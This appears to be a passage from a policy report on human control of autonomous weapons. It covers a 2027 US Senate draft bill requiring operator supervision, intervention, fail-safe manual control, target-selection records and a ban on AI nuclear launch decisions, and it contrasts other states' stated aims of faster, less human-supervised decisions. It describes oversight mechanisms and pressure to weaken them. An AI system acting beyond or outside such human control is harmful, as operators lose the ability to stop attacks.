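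The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to define human judgment more precisely. Its draft defence bill for 2027, finished on June 10, would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The military would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how a system selected its targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also set up a repository for failures and near misses, and would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. These requirements are better than "appropriate levels" because a tester can check whether an operator can stop an attack, though the tester would still need a stated time and number of machines. The draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent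 testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

### What other states have announced

Other states' public statements deal more with speed than with supervision. Probasco and colleagues collected examples up to 2023. Japan aimed to use AI to speed up decisions by 2027. A Russian statement described the prospect of "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in political and military decisions, which is close to the opposite of the American wording. These are ambitions, not binding rules, so they don't show how much freedom Russian or Japanese operators would give an AI in practice.

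A more cautious Australian study from 2020 judged that the AI of the time could not handle high-level strategic decisions, but it expected adversaries who adopted AI to decide much faster. That expectation pressures every state to supervise its machines less, even if its officials doubt the machines are ready.
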